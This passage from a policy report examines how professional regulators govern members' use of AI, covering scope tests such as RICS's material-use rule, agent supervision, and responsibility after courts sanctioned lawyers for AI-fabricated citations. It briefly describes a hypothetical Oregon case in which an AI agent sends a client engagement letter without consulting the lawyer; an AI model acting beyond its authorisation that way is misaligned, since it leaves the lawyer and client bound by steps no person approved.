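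The Bar Council replied that no new rules are needed for statements of case, which set out each side's claims, or skeleton arguments, which outline an advocate's submissions. Barristers must already act honestly, avoid misleading the court and have a proper basis for what they plead. These duties apply whether the barrister, a colleague or a computer program wrote the first draft. Extra rules would duplicate these duties and add complexity without giving the court much more protection.

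The Bar Council also objected that nobody has a clear and workable definition of AI. Barristers have long searched for cases in databases such as Westlaw, which increasingly have AI built in. The Bar Council saw no principled reason to make barristers disclose AI-assisted research when they need not disclose their use of these databases. APIL's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the response from an association of personal injury lawyers, likewise argued that current rules are sufficient and that a declaration would go against the UK's pro-innovation approach.

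The case for specific rules starts with failures under the existing ones. Wiggin's *AI and Court Documents* notes that the consultation followed several high-profile cases in which lawyers cited authorities that did not exist. It also quotes a senior judge, the President of the King's Bench Division, who warned that lawyers' use of AI needs oversight and a regulatory framework that "ensures compliance" with professional standards. Every lawyer in those cases already had a duty not to mislead the court, but on this view lawyers need to learn of their duties before a judge reprimands them.

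The Bar Council conceded that "at least some Rules or Practice Directions or Guidance" are necessary because courts cannot be sure that even lawyers understand AI. It also supported a new rule requiring witness statements to include a declaration that AI had not generated their content. A witness statement has to be in the witness's own words, and AI tools that improve text tend to suggest what the witness should say.

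The two positions are consistent because some breaches are easier to detect than others. An opponent can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist, but nobody can tell from a polished witness statement that software made a hesitant memory sound more certain. The witness may not realise it either. A specific rule is probably most useful where the finished document shows no sign of a problem, because the rule makes somebody ask how the document was produced.

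In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council largely agreed with the Bar Council. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the Civil Justice Council's final report left lawyers' own drafting to their regulators, but the council asked for a practice direction (a supplement to the court rules) to bring together and clarify the courts' existing approach.

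This seems a reasonable outcome for court filings. A lawyer who cites a case without opening it has broken a clear rule, and a second rule against the same conduct would probably not have stopped them. The argument for new rules is stronger when they cover routine steps that members would not derive from a general duty, such as sampling the output of an automated system. RICS's working group made a similar point in defence of its risk register, a document in which firms list risks and plan how to reduce them. The group argued that being aware of a risk does not oblige anyone to act on it.

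Drafters can test existing duties on realistic cases before they write anything. In July 2026, the Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies opened a discussion of ethical AI use by asking accountants how they would approach five dilemmas (ICAEW, *Five AI dilemmas*, 2026). If accountants who follow the same code give opposite answers, the code needs interpretation or a new rule. If they agree, an example in an advice note may be enough. The method is limited because people reading a published dilemma know it contains a problem, whereas an accountant at work may accept a wrong figure from an AI system without noticing that there was a decision to make.

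### One standard for all professions or one for each

The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees the 10 bodies that regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England. It also accredits registers of practitioners the law does not regulate, such as counsellors. On 27 February 2026 it held an online workshop with researchers from the University of Bristol on how to guide professionals who use AI.

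*How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 service users, 16 participants from regulators, one from an accredited register and four others at its workshop. Professionals who use AI were not represented because the organisers did not want to duplicate separate events that a national commission on AI in healthcare was holding for them. That is understandable, but it left the workshop short of people who could say from experience how long it takes to check an AI-written note during a full clinic. RICS, by comparison, had practising surveyors in the group that drafted its standard.

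In small-group discussions of scenarios, some participants felt that existing ethical guidance already covers AI, but others noted that professionals might struggle to apply it. In their report, Smith and colleagues suggest that regulators should start by helping people apply existing standards to AI rather than write wholly new ethical principles. They favour consistency across professions at a high level, with more detail for particular professions and uses where needed. They present these as points to explore, not as recommendations.

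The workshop also showed how hard it is to write guidance for everyone. Participants could not agree on a definition of AI, and they used "responsibility" to mean anything from logging a concern to paying for harm. One warned that guidance on all AI use risks "genericising it to the point it stops saying anything". On balance, the report supports requirements that vary with the risk of each technology, an approach RICS had rejected as too subjective. The difference is partly due to the kind of document, since professionals can be asked to weigh risks in guidance, but a disciplinary panel needs to know what the member was obliged to do.

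On 17 September 2026, the Professional Standards Authority's *Joint Statement of Intent* (2026) committed the Authority, all 10 regulators and 28 accredited registers to developing shared principles. *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations* (Bone, 2026) quotes the plan as one for "high-level principles". It will be harder for the 39 organisations to agree on wording that makes clear what a professional should do.

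A shared standard makes most sense where professionals work together. A doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist may all rely on the same AI summary of a patient's record. If they follow three different rules about checking it, each could assume that someone else has done so. Smith and colleagues also want patients to receive ethically consistent care whichever professional they see. Small registers would avoid the cost of writing rules on their own.

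Six health regulators have already tried this on a smaller scale by issuing joint principles for AI in professional education. The General Chiropractic Council's *GCC issues joint statement on use of artificial intelligence* explains that a shared approach gives clarity to education providers, particularly those whose programmes need approval from more than one regulator. Legal regulators may follow, since the Civil Justice Council asked them in its final report to explore joint guidance too.

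Separate standards are better suited to the errors that matter in each job. A barrister must protect a witness's own words, while a surveyor must notice when software has directed an inspection to the wrong part of a building. A general instruction to check AI output would help little with either problem. Regulators also have different legal powers, so they could not all enforce a common text in the same way. A shared professional standard would still not cover care workers who are not on a register, so the workshop report relies on employers and future legislation to protect the public there.

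RICS's standard lies between these options. It can cover valuers, quantity surveyors and building surveyors worldwide because it regulates conduct, such as keeping records and accepting responsibility, and leaves out the technical use of AI in each speciality. RICS refused to write a separate standard for sole traders but promised them a summary.

Health regulators could divide the work in a similar way. Common principles could define the terms and explain how to report a faulty tool, because a fault that a pharmacist finds may also affect a doctor using the same product. Each profession could then decide which tasks need a human and what a proper check involves. The common principles would have to come first, or each profession's rules would keep using the same words for different things.

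### Duties under the EU AI Act

Professional rules also have to fit with legislation. RICS tells members that the law prevails over its standard, gives the EU AI Act as an example, and requires them to record and report any conflict. As adopted in 2024, the Act contains two duties that overlap with professional guidelines. Article 4 requires organisations that provide or use AI to take measures to ensure their staff have sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use it in an informed way. This duty began to apply in February 2025. Article 26 requires organisations that use systems the Act classes as high-risk to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

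In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy, and postponing the rules for high-risk systems. A body with members in the EU should therefore take the duties and their dates from the current consolidated text rather than copy the 2024 wording into a guideline that will last for years.

Neither duty replaces a professional guideline, because both fall on organisations. A hospital could train its doctors and appoint a competent overseer while one doctor still accepted every AI suggestion. A professional body can hold that doctor to account directly.

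### How often to review the rules

AI changes faster than professional bodies can write binding rules. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), acknowledged that AI systems' capabilities are changing rapidly. The Council took 21 months from setting up its working group to publishing a final report, and the rule committee must still draft the practice direction. RICS surveyed its members 18 months before its standard took effect. Advice is not always much quicker, as the Bar Council took 22 months to revise its note.

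Ward (2026) reports in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* that RICS has promised to review its standard regularly, but gives no date. Firms must update their own AI risk registers at least every quarter. This division is sensible because a firm can respond to a new model long before RICS can consult on an amendment. But it depends on the firm noticing what has changed, and a sole trader may have neither the time nor the knowledge to do so.

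A body can change binding rules only as often as its members can keep up. If surveyors need three to six months to comply, a standard that changed twice a year would leave many of them permanently catching up. A fixed annual review, with amendments only where necessary, is probably about as often as a mandatory standard can change. The body can update examples and case studies more often. RICS has a separate category for such material, "practice information", which sets no requirements. But new examples that alter what members understand by "material impact" change the rule in practice, so members need notice of them too.

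Careful wording can make amendments less frequent. RICS's working group decided not to distinguish between bespoke and off-the-shelf systems because it expected all AI tools to become personalised to some extent. It also left out acceptable ranges for a model's uncertainty because experts had not agreed on any. But members get less precise instructions as a result.

Some events should prompt a review before the scheduled date. *Ayinde* helped prompt the barristers' guidance, and the FSMB set up its new workgroup partly to deal with loosely supervised AI. A body can prepare for such events by writing down the assumptions behind each requirement. If a rule depends on a professional reading every output before a client sees it, the body should review the rule when members start using systems that send output straight to the client.

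## Deciding which uses of AI the guideline covers

Whether members can follow a guideline depends largely on its scope. If it covers every program that contains AI, a surveyor may have to document a spell-checker, and members who face such pointless paperwork will stop taking the rest of the guideline seriously. But a guideline that covers only chatbots misses the AI inside ordinary software. According to the Oregon State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), a draft ethics opinion, many products that lawyers use every day, including word processors and research databases, now contain AI.

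### The material-use test

RICS's binding standard for surveyors draws the line at what the AI's output does to the service, whatever kind of program produced it. Pullinger and Rowlands start from a broad definition of AI, borrowed from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. It includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. They then limit the standard to outputs with a "material impact" on the surveying service. A surveyor applies the test in three steps:

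1. Ask whether the output is capable of influencing how the surveyor delivers the service. If not, the standard does not apply.
2. If it is, ask what kind of influence it has, given the facts of this particular use.
3. If the influence is material, record that conclusion and the reasons for it.

The standard explains that material outputs typically affect how the surveyor's work "is rendered meaningful". This phrase is vague, but the standard's three examples are clearer. An output is material if it summarises documents that the surveyor relies on to write a report, if it forms all or a significant part of an opinion, or if it recommends which part of a building to investigate for a fault. A recommendation about where to look is material even if it never appears in the report. The RICS Construction Journal adds that the list is not exhaustive.

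RICS's *Responsible use of AI*, a page of explanations for members, gives room bookings as an example of incidental use, but warns that other office uses may be material, such as a chatbot that answers customers or an assistant that writes emails to clients. The standard could therefore cover an assistant when it emails a client that a crack is harmless, but not when it arranges a meeting.

The record can be short. A firm might write that it uses a named program to summarise leases, and that this is material because its surveyors rely on the summaries when valuing property and a missed clause could change the valuation. The firm must also enter the system in a register, with its purpose, the date of first use and the date of the next review. Before using the system, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the job, but it can cover a whole type of work with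 one standing policy.

Members first decide whether a use is material, but RICS's Regulatory Tribunal makes the final decision, so a surveyor can apply the test in good faith and still get it wrong. RICS expects the grey areas to become clearer over time, but its own summary adds to the uncertainty. Kingsley Napley reported that the 2025 draft required scrutiny even of output with "the potential to materially impact" the service. The final standard dropped that phrase, but in the summary, *Key elements of the professional standard*, RICS still asks for a record of systems with that potential.

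In *The RICS sets global standards on the use of AI*, the consultancy Artefact expects the standard to apply to the vast majority of firms that use AI-enabled software. One of the working group's co-chairs is a director at Artefact.

### Drawing the line by technology or by risk

A professional body can instead write rules for a particular technology. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, did this in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). The guidance covers large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and systems built around them. This narrow scope let the FRC list five specific faults in the models' output: hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. A guideline for all AI could not assume that every system has these faults.

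Drafters who try to allow for future changes in technology can end up with a definition that excludes almost nothing. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) first defines generative AI as technology that creates new content. It later extends the term to "any current or future computational system that generates outputs, recommendations, or actions", which, read literally, includes a spreadsheet.

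Health care has a similar problem with product categories. In the UK, a program that counts as a medical device must meet safety and performance requirements before it goes on sale. The Professional Standards Authority has called for a clear definition of which AI tools count as medical devices, and for an assessment of the risks of wider uses that fall outside the existing categories.

A third option is to set duties according to the risk of the task. Smith and colleagues, whose workshop report leaned towards a risk-based approach, point out that professionals with different levels of skill can create different risks with the same tool. A fixed list of high-risk products would therefore be unreliable. A list of high-risk tasks would work better, but somebody would still have to decide which tasks belong on it.

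The three rules can give different answers for the same use, as these invented examples show:

| Use | Rule for generative AI only | Rule based on task risk | Material-use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot suggests a restaurant for a client lunch | Covered | Lightest duties, or none | Not covered |
| An image-recognition program flags roof defects | Not covered | Covered, with duties that match the danger of a missed defect | Covered |
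| A chatbot drafts a valuation opinion | Covered | Covered, with strict duties | Covered |

The RICS test is in effect a risk rule with a single threshold, because RICS describes AI use with a material impact as generally high-risk. Members do not have to argue over whether a use is medium or low risk, but a short lease summary requires largely the same paperwork as a complete AI-written opinion.

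The workshop participant who warned that guidance on all AI use could end up meaningless was speaking from a regulatory perspective. They blamed the term "AI", which they called "really unhelpful" because it covers so many different things. They wanted regulators to talk about individual technologies and vary their approach according to risk. Another comment was that principles that suit the simplest tools may not be relevant or justifiable for the most advanced.

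The objection is convincing for rules that prescribe steps, because no single checking procedure could suit both an email assistant and a program that looks for tumours. It is weaker for documents that only restate general duties. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Best Practices* (2026) applies to every Alabama lawyer who uses AI tools on client matters, but it creates no new ethical obligations, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). Alabama lawyers already had to be competent and protect confidences whatever software they used, so the guidance's broad scope adds little to their duties. A professional body can therefore state general duties for all AI and reserve detailed procedures for named tasks.

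### Six common uses

RICS wrote its test for surveyors, but other professions can use it by asking about the service they provide. Six common uses would come out as follows:

| Use | Material? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a meeting | Depends on the transcript's use | A transcript that nobody consults changes nothing, but one that supplies facts for advice can introduce a wrong figure |
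| Summarising a lease | Yes, if anyone relies on it | A missed clause can change the advice |
| Drafting a clinical letter | Yes | Another doctor may act on a wrong dose or fail to learn of an allergy |
| Suggesting a diagnosis | Yes | It can influence the doctor's central judgement |
| Formatting a report | Usually not | Fonts and headings do not affect the advice |
| An AI agent carrying out a whole task | Yes, if the task is part of the service | The agent's choices along the way shape the result |

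Transcription is the least clear-cut use. Participants at the workshop compared AI-written case notes to dictation, where doctors have long recorded notes for someone else to type and remained responsible for checking them. The comparison is a good argument that AI notes need no new principle of responsibility. But AI notes are still material, because an error in a patient's history could affect treatment, just as a typist's error always could.

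Unusual terms often make a lease risky to summarise with AI. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, writing for RICS, give the example of a summary that misses how an unusual break clause, which lets a party end the lease early, affects the client. Even an accurate summary can mislead someone who misunderstands its purpose. In an example from the FRC, a tool checks whether contracts contain leases and summarises only the lease sections. An auditor who takes this for a summary of the whole contract may never look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. Professionals should therefore judge materiality by how they use the output, which may differ from what the tool's designers intended.

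A suggested diagnosis remains material even if the doctor rejects it, because the test is whether the output could influence the service. In the pathology experiment described earlier, experts moved towards the AI's estimates even when their own were more accurate, so a doctor may be influenced by a suggestion without noticing.

Using AI to format a report can materially change its content without the professional noticing. An assistant asked to tidy the report may also shorten "no damp was visible in the areas inspected" to "no damp was found". A firm can keep formatting outside the guideline by using a tool that changes only the layout, or by comparing the text before and after formatting.

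### Hidden AI, subcontractors and clients

Professionals cannot apply a test of materiality if they do not know that a program contains AI. RICS acknowledges that surveyors sometimes use AI unknowingly, and that suppliers often call a product "AI-powered" without explaining which functions use it. For example, software for modelling a building may use AI only to detect clashes, such as a pipe that runs through a beam.

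A guideline can't fairly punish members for failing to identify AI that the supplier has not disclosed, but it can require them to ask. The RICS standard requires firms to send suppliers written questions before buying a system with a material impact, including one embedded in a larger product. If the supplier does not answer, the firm records the resulting risks. Because firms ask these questions before purchase, they could miss an AI feature added later by a software update. They must still assess a system before using it, but that only helps if somebody notices the update. Asking existing suppliers the same questions every year would be a sensible addition.

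Subcontractors' use of AI creates a similar problem. If a drone company uses AI to pick out the roof photographs worth examining, the selection influences the survey just as much as if the surveyor had run the program. The RICS standard has no section on subcontractors, though the RICS working group noted that a qualified surveyor already signs off reports that other people create. The surveyor is therefore responsible for the report but may not know that AI was used. The contract can require the subcontractor to declare any AI use that affects what it delivers.

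The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) warns lawyers that a chatbot supplier may build its product on other companies' software, and tells them to investigate those products too. This is a lot to ask of a sole practitioner, who may have to rely on the main supplier's answers.

A client's own use of AI is different because the professional neither chose the tool nor controls it. The RICS standard covers AI use by members and firms, so it does not apply when a client brings a chatbot's opinion. But the client's material can still influence the work, so a surveyor who receives an AI summary of a lease should ask for the lease itself, as they would if the client had written the summary. In May 2026, the Oregon State Bar's magazine published advice on working with clients who use AI and a review of recent court rulings on AI and the confidentiality of lawyer-client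 communications.

### Agents

A test based on outputs is harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent pursues a goal over several steps and can act on its own intermediate results before anyone sees them. Several professional bodies addressed agents in 2026, including the barristers' regulator. Its call for "absolute caution" gives barristers little idea of what they may do.

The Oregon State Bar was more specific in its February opinion, which allows lawyers to use chatbots and agents with prospective clients if they take precautions. The opinion describes a hypothetical lawyer who gives a system the goal of engaging a new client. The system creates one agent to collect the person's details, another to draft an engagement letter and a third to update the firm's records. An agent may then send the letter to further that goal without consulting the lawyer. The recipient could reasonably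 believe that they now have a lawyer, and in Oregon, whether a lawyer-client relationship exists depends on the client's reasonable belief.

The Oregon State Bar advises lawyers to require their approval before an AI agent takes independent actions. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) notes that the opinion treats the company providing the chatbot, rather than the agent itself, as the assistant the lawyer must supervise.

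An agent's steps can together create a lawyer-client relationship, even if each one, such as collecting a name or filling in a template, would probably seem immaterial to the lawyer on its own. Professionals should therefore apply the material-use test to the agent's whole task, and repeat it when the agent is given a new tool or a new kind of work.

California's guidance restricts what AI agents may do. In August 2025, the state's Supreme Court asked the State Bar of California to consider addressing agents. The State Bar responded by forbidding lawyers to let an agent make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review. An agent may never file a document or communicate with a court on its own. The more autonomy a system has, the more oversight the lawyer must provide. A list of forbidden actions is easier to apply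 than a test of influence, because a lawyer can find out whether an agent can file documents. The list would work well alongside the material-use test, which covers influence that involves no visible action.

The FRC's guidance is the most detailed on how agents fail. The regulator published it on 30 March 2026 for the technical teams that develop tools at audit firms. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator. One danger is that a small error grows as one part of the system passes its work to the next. Another is that the agent loses track of its goal because it repeatedly compresses the original instructions to fit the limited text it can process at once. The FRC suggests control points where a person reviews the work or authorises the next step, for example when an intermediate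 result is ready, before the agent takes a particular action, or after a set amount of time or activity.

The FRC illustrates this with a tool that helps auditors choose which sales contracts to test. A language model extracts terms that may indicate a risk of misstated revenue and evaluates the ambiguous ones. The system then scores each contract, and those above a threshold become the auditor's sample. The auditor considers whether the overall result fits what they know of the company, without checking every score. If the model cannot determine how to treat a term, the system refers the question to the auditor.

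The scores are clearly material, because they decide which contracts a person will test. The method is weak because it relies on the model to detect its own uncertainty, and the FRC warns elsewhere in the guidance that such tools can sound confident when they are wrong. If the model confidently misreads a risky contract as safe, nobody may ever open that contract, because it may be left out of the sample. The firm in the example therefore tests the tool on deliberately ambiguous contracts before using it, and tells auditors to watch for signs of unexpected risk among the contracts the tool did not select.

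## Assigning responsibility and enforcing it

In the FRC's example, an auditor might never open a risky contract because a language model scored it as safe. Under nearly every guideline, professionals remain responsible for their work whatever software they used, so the auditor would have to answer for the missed contract if the company's accounts later proved wrong.

Under the clause, members cannot blame the software for a mistake when they answer to a client, a judge or a disciplinary panel. It also lets a professional body act against the member, since it usually cannot act against the software's supplier. The principle is old. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of Justice held that a lawyer's duty to check AI research is no different from the responsibility a lawyer already has for a trainee's work or for information from an internet search.

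But the clause leaves open what everyone else must do. "Responsible" can mean having to do a task, explain what went wrong, pay for the harm or accept the blame, and these can fall to different people. Suppose a hospital buys a program that summarises patients' records. A summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, and a junior doctor with ten minutes for each patient prescribes penicillin. The doctor could have opened the full record. The supervising consultant had seen the program miss two allergies that month and warned nobody. The hospital set the ten-minute limit and never tested the program on its own records. The supplier had changed the model in an update without telling its customers. The doctor is responsible, but a guideline that holds only the doctor responsible gives the consultant, the hospital and the supplier no reason to change what they do.

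| Party | What it controls | What it can be asked to do | Who can enforce this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Whether to rely on an output | Check it, and correct any error | Professional body, court |
| Supervisor | Who does the work and who reviews it | Match the review to the junior's experience, and act on warnings | Professional body, court |
| Firm or institution that buys the system | Tools, time and training | Test the system, train staff and leave them time to check | Court, or a regulator with power over organisations |
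| Supplier | Design, testing and updates | Answer questions, and report faults and changes | The buyer, through the contract, or a product regulator |

### Names, supervisors and suppliers

RICS requires a named and suitably qualified surveyor to accept responsibility for using an AI output, as part of the written decision on whether that output is reliable. If four people have worked on a report, each can assume that one of the others checked the AI's part. When one person is named, a client or a disciplinary panel knows whom to ask, and the surveyor has a reason to check the output before accepting responsibility for it.

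A name on a document does not prove that anyone checked it, as LoDuca's signature in *Mata* showed. Drafters can reduce this problem by having signers state what they did. "I have compared this summary with the lease" is harder to sign carelessly than "I accept responsibility for this output", and a panel can more easily establish whether it was true.

The rules for lawyers also cover supervisors. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, managers must set policies, and they are also responsible for a colleague's breach if they ordered or approved it, or if they knew of it in time to limit the damage and took no reasonable action. English solicitors have a broader duty, since they remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf whether or not they knew about the problem.

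Firms can be liable too. A federal rule normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for an improper filing, and Delaware's state rules have a counterpart. This shared liability gives partners a financial reason to find out whether their AI policy works. A professional body that regulates firms, as RICS does, can impose duties on them directly. One that regulates only individuals can do so indirectly, by requiring any member who runs a team to give staff enough time and training to check AI output.

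Suppliers are the hardest to hold responsible. RICS requires firms to ask written questions before buying a system. These may expose a weakness, and they later prove that the firm asked, but they do not transfer the surveyor's duty to the supplier. A client who loses money will normally claim against the surveyor, who must then try to recover the loss under a contract that the supplier probably wrote. The wider law in England is still developing. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a draft statement on when the common law imposes liability for harm caused by AI (Pratt, 2026, *Lawyers using AI*).

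Professional indemnity insurance compensates clients when a professional has been negligent, so a client need not depend on a sole trader's savings. Paying a claim is separate from deciding who was at fault, and a professional body can still suspend the member responsible. If a policy was written before firms used AI agents, there may also be disputes over whether a loss came from professional negligence, a defective product or a computer failure. A sensible guideline is for firms to describe their AI use to the insurer and get written confirmation of cover.

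### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to these arrangements is that they can make the human operator a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over what happened. On this view, a hospital can buy a poor tool, cut the time for review and use the guideline to hold a nurse or pharmacist responsible for the result.

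Some of the evidence on over-reliance supports the objection. In the breast-screening experiment described earlier, qualified readers missed more of the cancers that the AI failed to flag when they used the AI than when they read without it. If most competent readers would miss the same cancer under the same conditions, punishing the one whose patient was harmed leaves those conditions in place for the next reader.

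Professionals cannot always protect themselves by refusing to use an AI tool. Employees may have no say in whether they use it, and refusing may also carry legal risk. *Courts Are Sanctioning Lawyers Who Use AI Carelessly*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, notes a British legal taskforce's warning that lawyers could be liable for declining to use AI at all.

The objection is much weaker when the professional had the time and means to find the error. A lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a case exists. In *Ayinde*, the High Court gave little weight to the suggestion that a barrister lacked textbooks and paid databases, because she could have searched the National Archives' website or gone to a law library. The fake-citation cases that dominate discussion of AI and responsibility are therefore poor examples of a moral crumple zone. They are also a poor model for medicine. A strict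 rule that is fair for citations may be unfair for scans, because a doctor has no quick and conclusive way to check an AI's reading of one.

Blame can also fall on a firm's junior staff. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania described a lawyer who filed a motion containing false citations, admitted her "wrongful reliance" and fired the firm's junior attorney. The dismissal may have been justified, but it doesn't address why a senior lawyer filed the motion unchecked.

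### Shared responsibility in health care

British health regulators have taken up Elish's idea. *Who is responsible?* (2026), which the Professional Standards Authority published after a workshop with the University of Bristol, lists shared accountability as a point to explore, as a way to prevent moral crumple zones and avoid blaming only frontline staff for risks that arise higher up. It also calls for making it easier for staff and patients to report concerns about AI. Reporting matters when dividing responsibility because a nurse who notices a fault usually cannot fix it. If the guideline requires the employer to respond to reports, a nurse who reports the fault has done their part, and the employer has to explain the next failure.

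The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare considered the question for the whole British health system. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, runs the Commission, which advises the government. Its call for evidence was open from December 2025 to February 2026. It drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current regulatory framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents included patients, clinicians, companies and regulators who chose to take part, so the figure does not measure opinion among health workers generally. *AI in healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that the findings pointed to significant reform without a complete overhaul.

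The Commission's recommendations, published on 10 September 2026, call for shared responsibility and closer monitoring of products after they go on sale, as reported in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The Commission argues that regulators designed the current approach largely for products that stay the same and can be assessed at a single point in time, whereas AI products may change quickly, perform differently in different places, and depend on the data, people and organisations around them.

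A strong argument against leaving everything to the professional is that only larger organisations can discover that a tool has become worse. If an update raises the share of summaries that omit an allergy from 1% to 2%, a doctor who checks a few summaries a day will probably not notice. A hospital that compares several thousand summaries can detect the change, and a supplier with data from many hospitals can detect it sooner. The doctor can still catch an individual omission by opening the record.

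Bone (2026) reports in *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* that the Commission also concluded that health professionals need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI. In an editorial for the same journal, *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies*, Marshall (2026) pointed out that the journal had told pharmacists this more than 18 months earlier and that several pieces of guidance had appeared since. More guidance of the same kind may not help, because a pharmacy body can explain a pharmacist's duties but cannot oblige a hospital to test an update or a supplier to announce one.

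When the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations, it said that a cross-government response would follow separately, so the recommendations do not change anyone's legal duties by themselves. In *PSA welcomes National AI Commission report* (2026), the Professional Standards Authority supported the Commission's approach across the whole system and called for consistent expectations about how professionals use AI.

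Shared responsibility can also leave each party waiting for another to act. A guideline can avoid this by giving each party a separate task. For example, the doctor checks the patient's record for allergies before prescribing, the hospital tests each update, and the supplier announces changes. An investigator can then judge each party on its own task without dividing the blame for one failure into percentages.

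### The *Ayinde* judgment

Courts have issued the most detailed public decisions on who is responsible for AI errors. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases together, using its power to enforce lawyers' duties to the court.

In the first, a charity, Haringey Law Centre, instructed a trainee (pupil) barrister to act for a man who needed temporary housing from the local council. Her written grounds cited five cases that did not exist and misstated the housing law. When the council's solicitor reported that he could not find the cases, the law centre's paralegal asked the barrister for copies several times, but she sent none. She drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the centre's chief executive, a solicitor, approved it after asking for "I" to be changed to "we".

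A judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The High Court then considered each person's part separately:

- The barrister denied using AI for her research. The court saw two possibilities: she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court. It decided not to start contempt proceedings but referred her to her regulator.
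- The solicitor had not knowingly misled anyone, but the council's letters had warned him and his response was inadequate. The court referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and asked it to consider what he had done to satisfy himself that the barrister was competent for the work.
- The paralegal was not at fault "in any way". She had passed every question to the solicitor or the barrister and followed their instructions.
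- The people who trained the barrister also faced questions. She said that nobody had checked her written work, while her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision. The court asked the Bar Standards Board to investigate.

The court did not pursue contempt, partly because proceedings against the barrister alone could not examine possible failings by those who had supervised her and allocated her work. This resembles the concern about moral crumple zones, though the court did not use the term. The law centre's shortage of money did not excuse it. The court accepted that the charity was overstretched, but suggested that this made it even more important to instruct lawyers who met professional standards.

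In the second case, a solicitor relied on his client for legal research, rather than the other way round. The client, who was claiming £89.4 million from two companies, one of them Qatar National Bank, had used AI tools and other online sources, and the solicitor used his research without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application. The client apologised and tried to take all the blame, but the court held that a lawyer cannot rely on a client for the accuracy of legal citations, and it referred the solicitor to his regulator. A professional who uses a client's AI output is therefore responsible for it, even if the professional did not use the tool.

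The court reviewed the warnings that the Bar Council and both regulators had published, and concluded that guidance alone is "insufficient" to address the misuse of AI. It called for "practical and effective measures" from the leaders of the profession, naming heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators, and warned that it would ask in future hearings whether they had met their responsibilities.

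### A ban in Strasbourg and a fine in Delaware

On 13 November 2026, the President of the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing or assisting anyone before the court for two years, according to the court's press release *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026). She had used AI to draft written observations that cited nonexistent cases, attributed invented paragraphs to real judgments, and relied on real cases that were irrelevant or plainly contradicted her argument.

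The lawyer called these "inaccuracies" and admitted that she had not checked enough. The judges considered this an understatement, because she had not checked some references at all and a quick search of the court's own database would have exposed many of the errors. So (2026), in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*, reports that the court spent considerable time verifying her observations and corresponding about them, and held that this had harmed the administration of justice. The ban covers only the Strasbourg court, so it does not by itself stop her practising in Romania.

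A case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, is instructive for anyone who writes rules for firms. In January 2026 Richard Rollo, of the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief that contained fabricated quotations and false descriptions of cases. When the other side pointed this out, he acknowledged that an AI tool had revised the text and blamed a paralegal's review for the failure to check it. His corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. He then complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court.

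On 1 July, in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) ordered Rollo and the firm to explain why she should not sanction them. She held that lawyers cannot delegate their duty to make reasonable inquiries before filing, and do not fulfil it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". The firm would share responsibility unless it could show exceptional circumstances.

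In November Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. The firm's July 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training before Rollo filed the brief. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He had left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. Will did not order another ethics course because Rollo had already completed several and helped lead the firm's training.

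The distinction between Rollo and his firm seems fair, because the firm had told its lawyers to check and Rollo, one of its most knowledgeable lawyers, did not. But the firm had also put him in charge of its AI work and let him try a tool that his colleagues could not use. A firm should expect unfamiliar errors when testing a tool, so it could have required a second lawyer to review anything produced with it. If a policy and a training record are enough to protect a firm, other firms may write policies and record training without checking whether anyone follows the rules.

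### Enforcement outside the courts

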